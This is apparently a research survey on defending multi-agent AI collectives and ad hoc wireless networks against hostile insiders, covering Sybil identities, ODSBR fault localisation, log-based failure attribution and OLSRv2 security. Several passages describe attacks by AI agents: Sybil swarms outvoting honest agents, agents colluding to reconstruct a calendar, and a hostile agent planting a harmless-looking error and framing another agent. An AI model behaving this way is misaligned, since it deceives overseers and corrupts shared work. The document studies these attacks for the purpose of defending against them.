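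An attacker with m new identities therefore has a total weight of m × w. To gain more weight, each identity has to make contributions that honest reviewers approve, or win the trust of agents outside the attacker's group. The attacker can't create that trust alone, just as it can't create attack edges alone.

The limit applies to each identity but doesn't restrict m. Johnson doesn't set a value for w. If it were 0.01, 1,000 newcomers would have a combined weight of 10, as much as ten agents with a perfect score of 1. In Johnson's simulations, which put every contribution to a vote, a contribution passed if the votes for it outweighed the votes against by 0.6. At a weight of 0.01 each, sixty newcomers could pass one by themselves if nobody opposed them. Johnson acknowledges that agent identities cost almost nothing and that enough of them could outweigh the most trusted legitimate agents.

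The rules also bar newcomers from reviewing contributions. If a platform enforced this, 1,000 newcomers would have no votes, and the attacker would first have to get them promoted, which takes a minimum number of interactions and a good enough record. Johnson considers the waiting period a weak barrier against a patient attacker. The work of earning good records grows in proportion to the number of identities, but an agent that writes acceptable contributions automatically may need very little effort for each one.

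An upper limit on each agent's voting weight is meant to prevent any single agent from dominating the votes, but makes it easier for an attacker to do so. The attacker can split its activity among several identities and keep each one below the limit, while honest agents use only one identity.

Johnson's simulations included malicious agents, and agents that built up trust to exploit it, but no Sybil attack, so they provide little evidence about this problem. The most effective rule in the simulations was to hide all votes until voting closed. Without it, the share of accepted contributions that were good fell from 82.6% to 74.4% under moderate adversity. The rule works by preventing agents from copying one another's votes. It wouldn't hinder a Sybil attacker, who can decide in advance how all of its identities will vote.

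### Registration, deposits and fees

Johnson suggests limiting how quickly new identities can appear and charging operators for registration. Other proposals bind each agent to a person. All of these make identities scarcer, but they restrict different things and burden honest users in different ways.

| Remedy | What it restricts | Cost in privacy | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified person | Influence per person | Someone must check documents or biometric data | Excludes people without accepted documents |
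| Verified firm | Influence per firm | Low for large firms, higher for sole traders | Excludes hobbyists and informal groups |
| Entry fee | Total number of identities | Payments may be traceable | Excludes people with little money |
| Deposit | Number of identities active at once | Payments may be traceable | Ties up honest users' money |
| Rate limit | Speed at which identities appear | None | Makes honest newcomers wait |

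**Verified persons.** *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links each agent to a human. An approved institution checks the user's identity and issues a signed credential. The user then proves that the credential is valid, without revealing anything else about themselves, using a zero-knowledge proof. A public blockchain records the user and links each of their agents to that record. The agent checks its operator's biometric data before it starts, and can prove to others that it is running the program it registered.

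One person can register several agents in this system, which is sensible because many people will have good reasons to do so. A collective could count votes by person, so that ten agents with the same owner would share one vote, but only if each person had a single record. Zero-knowledge proofs complicate this, because a proof that hides a user's identity may also hide that two registrations came from the same person. The institution would have to give each person one pseudonym for all their registrations.

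A public link between a person's agents lets others count them, but it also reduces privacy because anyone can follow those agents from one transaction to the next. If the person behind the pseudonym is identified even once, perhaps through a delivery address, the agents' whole transaction history can be traced to them. A separate pseudonym for each platform would reduce this risk, but platforms could then no longer recognise an attacker whom another platform had banned.

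In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that central registration doesn't suit agents that people can copy and delete at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust one another. In their framework, agents create their own identifiers from cryptographic keys. Four kinds of evidence support an identity: a fingerprint of the model, measurements of the agent's behaviour, the key itself, and a signed link to a responsible human, backed by collateral that the human can lose.

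Only the last of these does much against a Sybil attack, because an attacker can make as many keys as it likes, and honest agents may share a model and behave alike. That defense depends on how the responsible human proves who they are. Ramil and colleagues leave this to existing methods, including ordinary website logins. Many people have several such logins, so one attacker could appear as several responsible humans. A stricter check would bring back the authority that the framework is meant to avoid.

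**Verified firms.** Companies are often easier to check than people, since many countries keep public registers. Checking them also puts responsibility on an organisation that customers can sue. But an attacker can set up several companies, and the register may not show that they have the same owner. Setting up companies costs more than creating accounts, which may be enough protection when little is at stake.

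Who could do the checking depends on who runs the collective. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that belong to one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments where nobody is in charge. A single organisation can keep a list of its agents, as the owner of a sensor network can. Several organisations can each answer for their own agents and agree on how many votes each member has. In an open environment no one can impose such a rule, and this is the case that Douceur's argument covers.

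**Fees and deposits.** A fee is a resource test that uses money, so a rich attacker can buy more identities than a poor honest user can. Its advantage over a puzzle is that participants don't all have to take the test at the same moment, because an attacker can reuse a computer for another puzzle but can't spend the same money twice. At $5 per identity, 1,000 identities cost $5,000 whether the attacker buys them in a minute or over a year.

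A deposit is more like Douceur's storage test, because it restricts the attacker only while the money is locked up. If the refundable deposit is $5, an attacker with $5,000 can hold 1,000 identities at a time, withdraw the money after an attack, and register another 1,000. The platform could hold deposits for some months after an agent leaves, or confiscate them for proven misconduct. Neither measure requires proof that one attacker controls the 1,000 identities. But the delay also affects honest users, and confiscation creates a new reason to make false accusations.

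A platform could go further and make each agent's influence proportional to its deposit. Splitting $5,000 among 1,000 names would then give the attacker no more votes than keeping it under one name. This removes the incentive for a Sybil attack on votes without identifying anyone, but it gives control to whoever has the most money. It also doesn't stop false auditors, who only need to look like several independent people.

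**Rate limits** work best combined with another remedy. Suppose a platform admits 100 new agents a day, picked at random from 1,000 applications. If 900 come from one attacker, the attacker will get about 90 of the places, and most honest applicants will have to wait. A limit for each verified person or firm avoids this, but only where such verification exists. Even on its own, a rate limit gives the operator time to notice an unusual rush of newcomers.

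Even perfect registration would not stop real people from working together. Chugh and colleagues tested an attack in which several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday, and an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's weekly calendar. The attack worked in some runs. A limit on what each person may ask would not have prevented it, because each agent acted for a different person and made a request that looked harmless. The professor's agent could instead limit how much of the calendar it reveals to all students combined. That limit works equally well against five students and one attacker with five names, but honest students who ask late might get no answer.

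## Can a sender locate a fault without trusting the nodes in between?

Watchdogs and reputation systems depend on what nodes report about their neighbours, so colluding nodes can protect one another. ODSBR, a protocol Awerbuch and colleagues described in full in 2008, doesn't use these reports. The sender accepts only acknowledgements it can check with a secret key, and works out where packets disappear from the acknowledgements that are missing.

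### A binary search along the path

Suppose A sends packets to E through seven relays, R1 to R7, so the path has eight links. R5 is a black hole. The numbers below are the settings from Awerbuch and colleagues' simulations.

1. E acknowledges every packet that arrives. The acknowledgement includes a MAC calculated with a key that only A and E share, so no relay can forge it.
2. A counts the missing acknowledgements for its last 100 packets. If at least 10 are missing, A registers a fault.
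3. A adds the name of the middle relay to a list inside its next data packets. Relays on this list, called probes, must acknowledge those packets too.
4. If the losses between two neighbouring probes reach the threshold, A adds another probe halfway between them. It continues until the suspect stretch is a single link.

| Fault | Probes so far | Suspect stretch | Links in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A to E | 8 |
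| 2 | R4 | R4 to E | 4 |
| 3 | R4, R6 | R4 to R6 | 2 |
| 4 | R4, R5, R6 | R4 to R5, or R5 to R6 | 1 |

R4 acknowledges the packets and E doesn't, so they must disappear after R4. R6 doesn't acknowledge them either, which leaves only the link on each side of R5. For a path of n links, the search takes about log₂ n halvings, so doubling the path's length adds only one. In this example, the search takes three halvings after the fault that starts it, and A loses about 40 packets in total.

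R5 can't block the request to a probe without dropping the data packet that carries it, which adds to the losses A is counting. It can't secretly remove a probe from the list either, because the list has a MAC for each probe and an honest relay discards the packet if a MAC is missing or wrong. A then registers the loss next to R5.

The acknowledgements need protection too. If each probe sent its own separately, R5 could discard only those from R7 and make the link between R6 and R7 look faulty. *An On-Demand Secure Routing Protocol Resilient to Byzantine Failures* (Awerbuch, Holmer and colleagues, 2002), which describes the first version of the protocol, solves this by having each probe wait for the next probe's acknowledgement and combine it with its own. If R5 discards the combined message, R4 eventually sends its own acknowledgement alone, and A records the loss on the stretch after R4.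 Probes nearer to A wait longer, so R4 doesn't give up while R6 is still waiting. At 250 milliseconds per link in each direction, R4 waits two seconds and R6 waits one.

### Why the blame falls on a link

At the end of the search, A identifies the link from R5 to R6 as faulty if R5 acknowledges the packets before dropping them, and the link from R4 to R5 if R5 doesn't acknowledge them. R5 can therefore choose which of its own links A identifies, but it can't make A identify a link between two honest nodes.

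A still doesn't know which end of the link is at fault. If A blames the link from R4 to R5, R5 may have received the packets and hidden it, R4 may have acknowledged them without sending them on, or the two may have moved out of range of each other. When most nodes are hostile, it is provably impossible to trace such a fault to one node, even with an elaborate voting procedure. ODSBR therefore penalises the link rather than either node. An honest R4 loses some traffic over that link, but its links to other nodes are not penalised.

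Every link starts with a weight of 1, and A doubles a link's weight each time it finds that link faulty. A then prefers the route with the lowest total weight. Suppose the only alternative to the eight-link path is a ten-link path with no detected faults. When A first finds a link in the shorter path faulty, that path's weight rises to 9, so A keeps using it. When A finds the same link faulty again, the weight rises to 11, and A switches to the longer path.

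To decide when a penalised link can recover, A divides the number of packets lost in the search by the threshold, so 40 lost packets at a threshold of 10% give 400. If this is the only penalised link, A must deliver 400 packets before it lowers the link's weight. In the 2002 version, the weight then halves. In the 2008 text, it returns fully to its starting value, although the proof still assumes halving.

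Because ODSBR never excludes a node, false alarms do little damage. If A found every link faulty once, all the weights would double and A would choose the same routes as before. The threshold can therefore be set low, which matters because an attacker can drop 9% of packets indefinitely without triggering a search. According to the 2002 analysis, an attacker that alternates between causing faults and staying just below the threshold can cause losses of up to twice the threshold. Awerbuch and colleagues suggest varying the threshold at random so that attackers can't aim just below it.

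ODSBR also uses the weights to counter rushing attacks. E's reply spreads through the whole network, and relays add their names and signatures as they pass it on. A relay that has already forwarded one copy also forwards a later copy whose route has a lower total weight. A rushed copy therefore has only a brief advantage, unless its route has the lowest total weight.

### Wormholes between compromised nodes

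Packet leashes can't stop a wormhole between two admitted nodes. ODSBR treats the wormhole as an ordinary link between two relays and doesn't try to prevent it. If the relays start dropping packets, A's search leads to their link, and A doubles the link's weight.

This takes longer when there are many hostile nodes. Five nodes that can all tunnel packets to one another have ten false links between them, and A may have to convict several of these before an honest route becomes cheaper. Awerbuch and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage:

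lost packets − ρ × delivered packets ≤ b · k · N · (log₂ n)²

Here ρ is approximately the tolerated loss rate, b is the number of losses that count as a fault, k is the number of hostile nodes, N is the total number of nodes, and n is the length of the longest clean path. With b = 10, k = 5, N = 50 and n = 8, the limit is 22,500 packets. All the senders together sent only about 14,700 packets in one of the simulations, so the proof guarantees that the damage is finite but is little help in predicting how much to expect.

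The guarantee holds only if A and E are honest, at least one path between them is clean, and an authority controls who may join. An attacker with unlimited names could keep creating links with a weight of 1. ODSBR doesn't protect against jamming, or against nodes that exhaust others by sending them messages with invalid signatures to check. It also doesn't stop a wormhole that delivers everything and only observes who communicates with whom.

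### ODSBR and AODV under attack

In the simulations, 50 honest nodes and up to ten hostile ones shared a field one kilometre square. Ten connections ran for 300 seconds. The table shows the share of packets delivered, averaged over 30 runs.

| Attack | Hostile nodes | AODV | ODSBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black holes in random positions | 10 | About 70% | About 95% |
| Black holes with rushing | 10 | About 40% | Over 90% |
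| One wormhole across the centre | 2 | 41% with rushing | About 70% |
| Linked wormholes covering the field, with rushing | 5 | 20% | 60% |

The top two rows give ODSBR results for nodes that moved slowly or not at all, and the bottom two for nodes that moved faster. At a top speed of one metre per second, ODSBR delivered more than 80% of packets in every attack. At high speed it delivered only 84% without attackers and 76% with ten black holes, because moving nodes broke routes faster than it could replace them.

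The hostile nodes' position mattered more than their number. At one metre per second, two well-placed nodes that combined a wormhole with rushing reduced AODV's delivery from 96.6% to 51.4%, the most damage per hostile node of any attack.

In these simulations, the program asked all relays for acknowledgements as soon as it detected a fault, instead of using the binary search (Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues, 2004, *Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Ad Hoc Wireless Networks*). This finds the faulty link after two faults, but A then needs a shared key with every relay. That is reasonable on short paths, but the binary search should work better on long ones. The hostile nodes dropped every data packet, so the simulations also didn't test attackers that try to stay below the threshold.

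The comparison is with AODV, which has no protection at all. Awerbuch and colleagues argue that protocols such as SEAD and Ariadne would do no better against these insiders, who hold valid keys, but they didn't simulate those protocols. To protect against these attacks, ODSBR sends more routing messages than AODV at every speed, and an acknowledgement for every packet delivered.

### Checking delegated work

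ODSBR works because E can check immediately whether a packet arrived intact. A delegated task seldom has a trusted recipient at the far end. The last agent does the work, and the result usually returns through the same intermediaries. The originator therefore has to check the result, and if it can't reliably recognise a fault, it can't reliably locate one.

Code with automatic tests comes closest to the radio case. Suppose eight agents edit a program in turn, each signs its version, and the final version fails a test that the original passed. The originator can test the fourth version, then the second or sixth, and then needs only one more test to find the edit that broke the program. But this method finds only faults that the tests cover, and ordinary tests would probably have missed the hidden function in He and colleagues' attack.

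Some other tasks allow an easy check. A traveller's assistant can ask the hotel directly whether the booking exists. It has no similar check for open-ended advice, such as which hotel is the best value, and would have to rely on another LLM's judgement.

The halving method also assumes that a fault persists along the path. This is true of a dropped packet, which doesn't reappear further along, but an agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake or add one of its own. If the fourth of eight versions looks sound, the fault that matters is not necessarily in the second half. ODSBR also counts losses over 100 packets before it flags a fault, and two agents may never do 100 jobs together.

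Link weights could be easier to apply to agents than the search. An operator could keep a weight for each pair of agents that hand work to each other, and double it when work passed between them turns out badly. An honest agent with one bad partner would keep working with its other partners. An agent whose handoffs went wrong with many partners would be the likely culprit. No experiment has tested this with agents, and like ODSBR, the scheme would need control over who may join.

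### Tracing a failure in the logs

Where no easy check exists, researchers have tried to find the cause of a failure by having an LLM read the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this purpose, with 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. One system was built by hand, and an algorithm generated the others.

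For each log, a method has to identify the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total looking for these errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion. They judged from the logs what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning the tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using an LLM to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until the LLM found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain it. The best accuracy for naming the agent at fault was 53.5%, and the best for naming the exact step was 14.2%.

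Later methods do considerably better. The table gives results without access to the correct answer to the task, as would be normal in practice.

| Method | Hand-built system (58 logs): agent | Hand-built system: step | Generated systems (126 logs): agent | Generated systems: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 50.0% | 22.4% | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | 63.8% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 55.2% |
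| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

The top two rows come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). The method first maps which earlier results each step in the log used. A second agent then works backwards from a suspicious step and moves the blame to an earlier one only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there. On the generated systems, this scored almost nine percentage points higher than having the same model simply read the log.

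*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which also follows errors through the log but separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. EMFA selects up to four candidate errors and uses an LLM to judge whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on the generated systems fell from 50% to 33%.

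The ranking on the hand-built system means little. In only 58 logs, EMFA found 19 correct steps, BLADE found 18, and Adaptive Influence Graphs found 17. The methods also ran on different models.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by running eight methods on the same model. Its own method, also called BLADE, partly resembles ODSBR because it examines the handoffs between steps. For each selected handoff, it checks whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed on one it had inherited, or repaired it. A final judgement based on the whole log can overrule these findings. Across five sets of logs, BLADE averaged 57.6% accuracy in identifying the exact step, compared with 52.0% for reading everything at once and 47.7% for the halving method, which tied with BLADE on two of the sets. Running BLADE on all 1,228 logs cost about $1.90 in total, so an operator could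 afford to examine every failure.

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers built Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, by inserting a single error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed, so they know the cause. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compare the steps in each log, and it found 90.9% of the planted errors. A version trained on TraceElephant, a benchmark of natural failures, found 27.1%, compared with 18.8% and 11.0% for the two other trained methods in the test.

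Part of this gap comes from log length, since the Who&When Pro logs had about six candidate steps each and the TraceElephant logs had about 27. The planted errors may also leave traces. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs of one system, a leftover record of the original instructions revealed which step had been changed. They removed it before testing, but scores from studies that left it in could be too high. In their own results, a step with a suspicious handoff was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases with planted errors in that system, but in only 11.9% of the natural failures in Who&When.

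A hostile agent that adds one false step to otherwise sound work may be harder to catch than a similar planted error. The agent would choose an error that looks harmless, and could word its messages so that suspicion falls on another agent. In ODSBR, cryptography limits what R5 can make A believe about other nodes, but an LLM reading a log has no such protection.

Longer logs also take more tokens to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result, follows the handoffs backwards and shows the model mainly the steps that contributed to that result. The paper includes LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps. In the main tests, which also covered Who&When, the method was 1.8% to 3.3% more accurate than the best competitor and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

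### When a failure has no single culprit

Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable opinions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately reviewed 289 logs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another might consider it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that LLMs scored badly on Who&When because that benchmark accepts only one answer.

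This can't be the whole explanation, because the planted errors have a known cause and the best methods in Guo and colleagues' comparison still missed 43% of them in a system whose agents debate and 35% in one whose agents work in sequence. But the explanation does suggest that operators should ask for several possible causes instead of one.

A failure can also have several causes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that Who&When has no such cases and involves few agents. Their benchmark, BLAME, uses a medical rehabilitation system and a share-trading system, and counts an answer as correct only if it identifies every faulty part and no others. This models an attack by colluding agents better than Who&When does.

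Operators can learn more by running a failed task again with one thing changed. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that does this where possible, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the cause remains unclear, the system records several causes or "unknown", which avoids retraining a model to work around a broken tool. ODSBR similarly identifies a faulty link without choosing between its two ends.

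Even the best methods in the table name the wrong agent in at least a quarter of cases. Excluding agents on that evidence would remove many innocent ones. A small penalty that fades, as in ODSBR, would do less harm when the verdict is wrong, and the penalties for repeated failures could still add up.

### Separate routes and shared mistakes

A sender can also use several routes at once instead of locating the fault. Awerbuch and colleagues describe two protocols that do this. SDT spreads each message over several paths that share no relays, and Ariadne can send a share of its packets along each available path. Both work well in a dense network, but in a sparse one every available path may contain an attacker.

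An originator could likewise give the same task to several agents and compare the results. It would need only a way to tell whether two answers agree, not a test for correctness, so this method suits factual questions and calculations. It doesn't suit travel planning, because two good plans may have nothing in common and a disagreement between them wouldn't reveal a fault. It also doesn't suit tasks that change something in the world, because repeating them would create duplicate bookings or payments. The originator could still ask several agents for a recommendation and let one of them make the booking.

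The benefit depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, and wrong agents always give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, at least two agents are wrong, and so the majority vote is wrong, in 2.8% of cases. If all three always fail together, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. If half of each agent's errors are common to all three and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

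Copies of one model are probably near the bad end of this range. They share the same knowledge gaps and tend to misread ambiguous requests in the same way. If an instruction hidden in a web page misleads one copy, it will probably mislead the others that read the page.

Using different models should help, though they may have learned the same error from similar training data or rely on the same false source. Different agents may also hire the same subcontractor. If two travel planners both use booking agent C, C can spoil both routes, though they look separate to the originator. A radio sender can avoid this by comparing the relays listed for each route, if no node uses several names. To do the same, the originator would need each planner to disclose everyone it hired, and would have to trust it to leave nobody out.

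## Which ad hoc defences were adopted outside simulations?

Researchers measured the benefits of the watchdog, CONFIDANT, OCEAN and ODSBR in simulations, in which a program moves simulated nodes around a field and calculates which of them can hear each other, so the reported gains are only as reliable as those simulations. The record of these defences' use in real networks is less encouraging.

### An audit of 151 papers

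*MANET Simulation Studies* (Kurkowski, Camp and Colagrosso) reviewed the 151 full papers published from 2000 to 2005 at MobiHoc, a leading conference on ad hoc networks. Of these, 114 (75.5%) used simulation. Fewer than 15% were repeatable, meaning that another researcher could rerun the study from what the paper disclosed.

| Information | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Name of the simulator | 80 of 114 |
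| Version of the simulator, if public | 7 of 58 |
| Whether others could get the code | 0 of 114 |
| How the program generated random numbers | 0 of 114 |
| Radio range of the nodes | 62 of 109 |
| Number of simulation runs | 39 of 109 |
| Confidence intervals on the plots | 14 of 112 |

The totals differ because some questions did not apply to every paper.

These omissions can hide serious errors. One version of NS-2, the most common simulator in the audit, had 674 settings. NS-2 also starts from the same random seed unless the user changes it. A researcher who forgets can run a simulation ten times, get the same result each time, and wrongly conclude that the average is very stable. The choice of simulator can also change the results. In *On the Accuracy of MANET Simulators*, Cavin, Sasson and Schiper (2002) ran one simple algorithm in three popular simulators and got significantly different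 results.

The audit by Kurkowski and colleagues covered ad hoc research in general, not security in particular. Buchegger and Le Boudec presented their performance analysis of CONFIDANT in 2002 at the conference they audited, but the audit did not publish scores for individual papers. Some security studies were more careful than average. Bansal and Baker, for example, named their simulator, GloMoSim, and stated how many runs they averaged.

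### Settings that make a defence look good

A repeatable simulation can still be too easy. One scenario in the audit placed 36 nodes, each with a radio range of 1,061 metres, in a field three kilometres square. The average route had only 1.67 hops, so most pairs of nodes could communicate directly and the simulation hardly tested routing.

**Random movement** was the usual choice. Of the 38 papers that named their model of movement, 25 used the "random waypoint" model, in which each node travels to a random point, pauses and picks another. Only two used a model in which nodes move in groups. Under random movement, a hostile node drifts away from its victims, which soon have other neighbours to use. A real attacker could stay where many routes cross, and in Awerbuch and colleagues' simulations an attack by two well-placed nodes did more damage per node than any other. Random movement would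 also make Piro and colleagues' method of finding Sybil identities look better than it is, because honest nodes would hardly ever travel together.

Movement makes watchdogs less accurate. In *Black-hole Attacks in P2P Mobile Networks Discovered through Bayesian Filters*, Hortelano, Calafate and colleagues simulated 50 nodes with a watchdog that keeps a fading Beta score for each neighbour, much as CONFIDANT does. When the nodes were stationary, which the paper calls unrealistic, the watchdog found every attacker, whether there were 5 or 25, with almost no false positives. When the nodes moved at 5 to 20 metres per second, it missed some attackers and flagged some honest nodes.

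**A fixed share of attackers** is another common simplification. In the simulations of the watchdog and CONFIDANT, the bad nodes misbehaved from the start and no new ones arrived. A scoring system then only has to identify the bad nodes once, whereas in an open network new attackers can keep arriving.

A defence may benefit most from attackers that don't adapt. Most simulated black holes drop every packet, so any threshold eventually catches them. Hortelano and colleagues chose settings that halve the weight of old evidence every two seconds. An attacker that knew this could forward packets normally for ten seconds, reducing the weight of its earlier conduct to about 3% of the original. They also tuned these settings at the same speeds they later used to compare their watchdog with an older one. The new watchdog made about 20% fewer false accusations, but the tuning may explain part of that.

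Some studies of monitoring assume away its difficulties. *Selective Watchdog Technique for Intrusion Detection in Mobile Ad-Hoc Network* (2014) describes a test with ten nodes, only one of them malicious, so attackers could not collude. It assumes that every link works in both directions, that the sender and receiver are honest, that no two nodes share a hardware address, and that nodes can overhear their immediate neighbours. A good result under these conditions is little evidence that the technique overcomes the weaknesses Marti and colleagues listed 14 years earlier.

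### A watchdog on four laptops

Buchegger, Tissières and Le Boudec (2003), in *A Test-Bed for Misbehavior Detection in Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, built a watchdog for real Wi-Fi cards. They ran the DSR routing protocol on four laptops in a row and programmed attackers to drop one packet in ten, alter the routing information in packet headers, or forge route errors. The watchdog detected the attacks in every experiment.

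No collisions between transmissions occurred in any of the experiments, even with heavy traffic, although Marti and colleagues had feared that collisions would mislead the watchdog. A node normally heard its neighbour forward a packet within 10 milliseconds. Listening did not slow the network down, even though three of the laptops had processors that were slow for the time. Packet loss was no higher than with ordinary acknowledgements, and sometimes lower, because overhearing a packet replaces a separate acknowledgement.

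Other problems appeared only on real equipment. The Linux networking software discarded overheard packets before the watchdog could examine them, so the researchers had to modify the software. Many versions of Linux also set a packet's identification number to zero for security reasons, but the watchdog needed that number to tell packets apart.

The watchdog still couldn't determine whether a silent neighbour was dropping packets or had moved out of range, which was its most serious limitation. Overhearing a later packet from that neighbour suggests that it is still nearby, but doesn't prove it. Buchegger and colleagues did not report a rate of false accusations or test what happens after detection, when nodes share their findings and isolate the culprit. The experiment therefore confirms that a watchdog can detect simple attacks, but not that a reputation system built on it improves delivery.

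Four laptops are also too few to settle the question of collisions. *A reactive algorithm for deducing nodal forwarding behavior* (2020) calls watchdogs unreliable because wireless transmission is imperfect, and notes that many reputation systems depend on radios that transmit in all directions on a single channel. A rooftop router with a directional antenna doesn't transmit in all directions. Encrypting each link also defeats the watchdog, because neighbours can no longer read what a node forwards.

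Real networks of this kind were also much smaller than the simulated ones. In *Lessons from an Ad hoc Network Test-Bed*, Borgia, Conti and colleagues refer to an "ad hoc horizon" of two to three hops and 10 to 20 nodes for the Wi-Fi of the time, beyond which relaying brought little benefit. Routes this short have few links for ODSBR's binary search to check.

### The standard: one key for everybody

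The IETF took a simpler approach when it standardised security for OLSRv2, the successor to OLSR. *Integrity Protection for the Neighborhood Discovery Protocol (NHDP)* (Herberg, Dearlove and Clausen, 2014) specifies a secret key that all routers in the network share.

1. The sender adds the current time to its routing message.
2. It calculates a MAC of the message with the shared key. For this calculation it treats the hop count and hop limit as zero, because relays have to change them along the way.
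3. It attaches the MAC and sends the message with the real hop values.
4. The receiver discards the message if the MAC is missing or wrong, or if the message is too old.

Every implementation of OLSRv2 must include this mechanism, but operators may use another or, against the standard's advice, none. A protected router ignores unprotected ones, so the two groups form separate networks. If volunteers switched the protection on at different times, the network would be split until everyone had done so.

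Any router that has the key is trusted. The standard does not cover how routers get the key, how to recognise a compromised router, or how to exclude one. The MAC doesn't identify the sender, since every router with the key could have calculated it.

*Security Threats to the Optimized Link State Routing Protocol Version 2* (Clausen, Herberg and Yi, 2017) examines which of the known attacks still work when this protection is on.

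| Attack | Attacker without the key | Attacker with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as another router or inventing links | Blocked | Possible |
| Attracting traffic and dropping it | Blocked | Possible |
| Forcing other routers to recalculate routes constantly | Blocked | Possible |
| Changing the hop limit of a message | Possible | Possible |
| Wormhole | Possible | Possible |

The MAC doesn't cover the hop limit, so an attacker can change it without the key. The attacker quickly sends out a copy of an honest router's announcement with a very low hop limit, and routers soon stop forwarding the announcement. A separate MAC for each hop would prevent this, but every router would then need to trust each of its neighbours. SEAD's hash chain protects a hop count without requiring that trust, but it is not part of the standard.

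The timestamp limits how long an attacker can store a message before replaying it, but it doesn't stop a wormhole. Temporal leashes, Hu and colleagues' defence against wormholes, need clocks that agree to within a few hundred nanoseconds. The standard counts time in whole seconds, which is too coarse for this purpose because light travels 300,000 kilometres in one second. According to Herberg and colleagues, many ad hoc networks can't synchronise their clocks to much better than a second, because their connections are slow and unreliable.

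A single hostile router that has the key can divert another router's traffic. Suppose six routers, A to F, are connected in a row, and a hostile router, X, joins next to F under A's name. Routers closer to X than to A's real neighbour, B, then send traffic meant for A to X. A can detect this when it receives F's announcement of a link to A that doesn't exist. But F is honest, and routers that ignored its announcements would also lose its genuine links.

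X can also exhaust the network through A's announcements, without directly announcing anything false to the network. It chooses A as its relay, waits for A to announce the link to everyone, declares the link lost, and starts again. Each change makes every router recalculate its routes. Clausen and colleagues point out that once the operator has identified a router like X, removing it means giving every other router a new key.

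### Community networks that anyone can join

A shared key suits a network whose owner decides who may join, but community networks have no such owner. Residents put routers on their own roofs and connect them to their neighbours', often because no commercial provider serves the area well. *Cooperation in Open, Decentralized, and Heterogeneous Computer Networks* (Neumann, 2017) reports that such networks have grown to cover thousands of square kilometres and connect tens of thousands of nodes. OLSR is one of the protocols they commonly use.

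Community networks came closest to the open networks of strangers that the security research had in mind, and they were poorly protected. Neumann warns that any single node can stop an entire network from working, and that the other nodes can neither prevent this nor route around it. Clausen and colleagues mention FunkFeuer, a community network with roughly 400 participants, and say that assuming people in such networks will behave well is "naive". They compare the situation with e-mail servers, which once accepted messages from anyone but now require a login because of abuse.

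A shared key would be of limited use here, because a network that gives the key to everyone who wants to join also gives it to attackers.

Neumann's alternative, SEMTOR, lets each participant decide which nodes to trust. The owner of node E publishes a signed list of the nodes that may carry traffic to E, and the other nodes follow that list only for traffic to E. The owner of another node can trust a completely different set, so participants don't have to agree on which nodes to trust. If E's owner trusts the wrong node, the owner can publish a new list that excludes it, but someone has to discover the problem first.

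SEMTOR is part of the routing program BMX7 and runs on routers that cost 10 euros. *Enabling individually entrusted routing security for open and decentralized community networks* (2018) reports that SEMTOR supports networks with hundreds of nodes, even though it uses public-key signatures. These tests show that SEMTOR is practical on cheap equipment, but they aren't evidence that many networks adopted it, and the largest community networks have far more nodes.

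Neither the OLSRv2 standard nor SEMTOR uses a watchdog or a reputation score, and there is little sign that either defence ever ran in a large network. The IETF chose shared keys and let the operator decide who could join. Open community networks relied mostly on their members' goodwill. Military radios could be an exception. An army can load keys before it issues the radios, so it could easily keep membership closed. But civilian standards and community networks don't show whether military radios also monitor one another, or how well the newer radio meshes sold to consumers withstand attack.

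### Why so few defences were adopted

**Few open ad hoc networks existed.** In *Multi-hop Ad Hoc Networking*, Conti (2007) found that general-purpose mobile ad hoc networks (MANETs) did not yet exist in the real world. In a companion article, Conti blamed unrealistic assumptions, especially that ordinary consumers would use these networks on a large scale and that enough active devices would always be nearby. Bouckaert, Naudts and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Making ad hoc networking a reality* that few of the many promising proposals had led to practical solutions on real systems. In *From MANET to people-centric networking*, Conti, Boldrini and Pagani (2015) called MANET protocols a "cold" research topic.

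Relaying survived in more specialised networks, such as sensor and vehicle networks. A sensor network usually has one owner, who knows which devices belong to it and has less need to score unfamiliar devices. This is probably the main explanation, but it can't be the only one, because community networks were both large and open.

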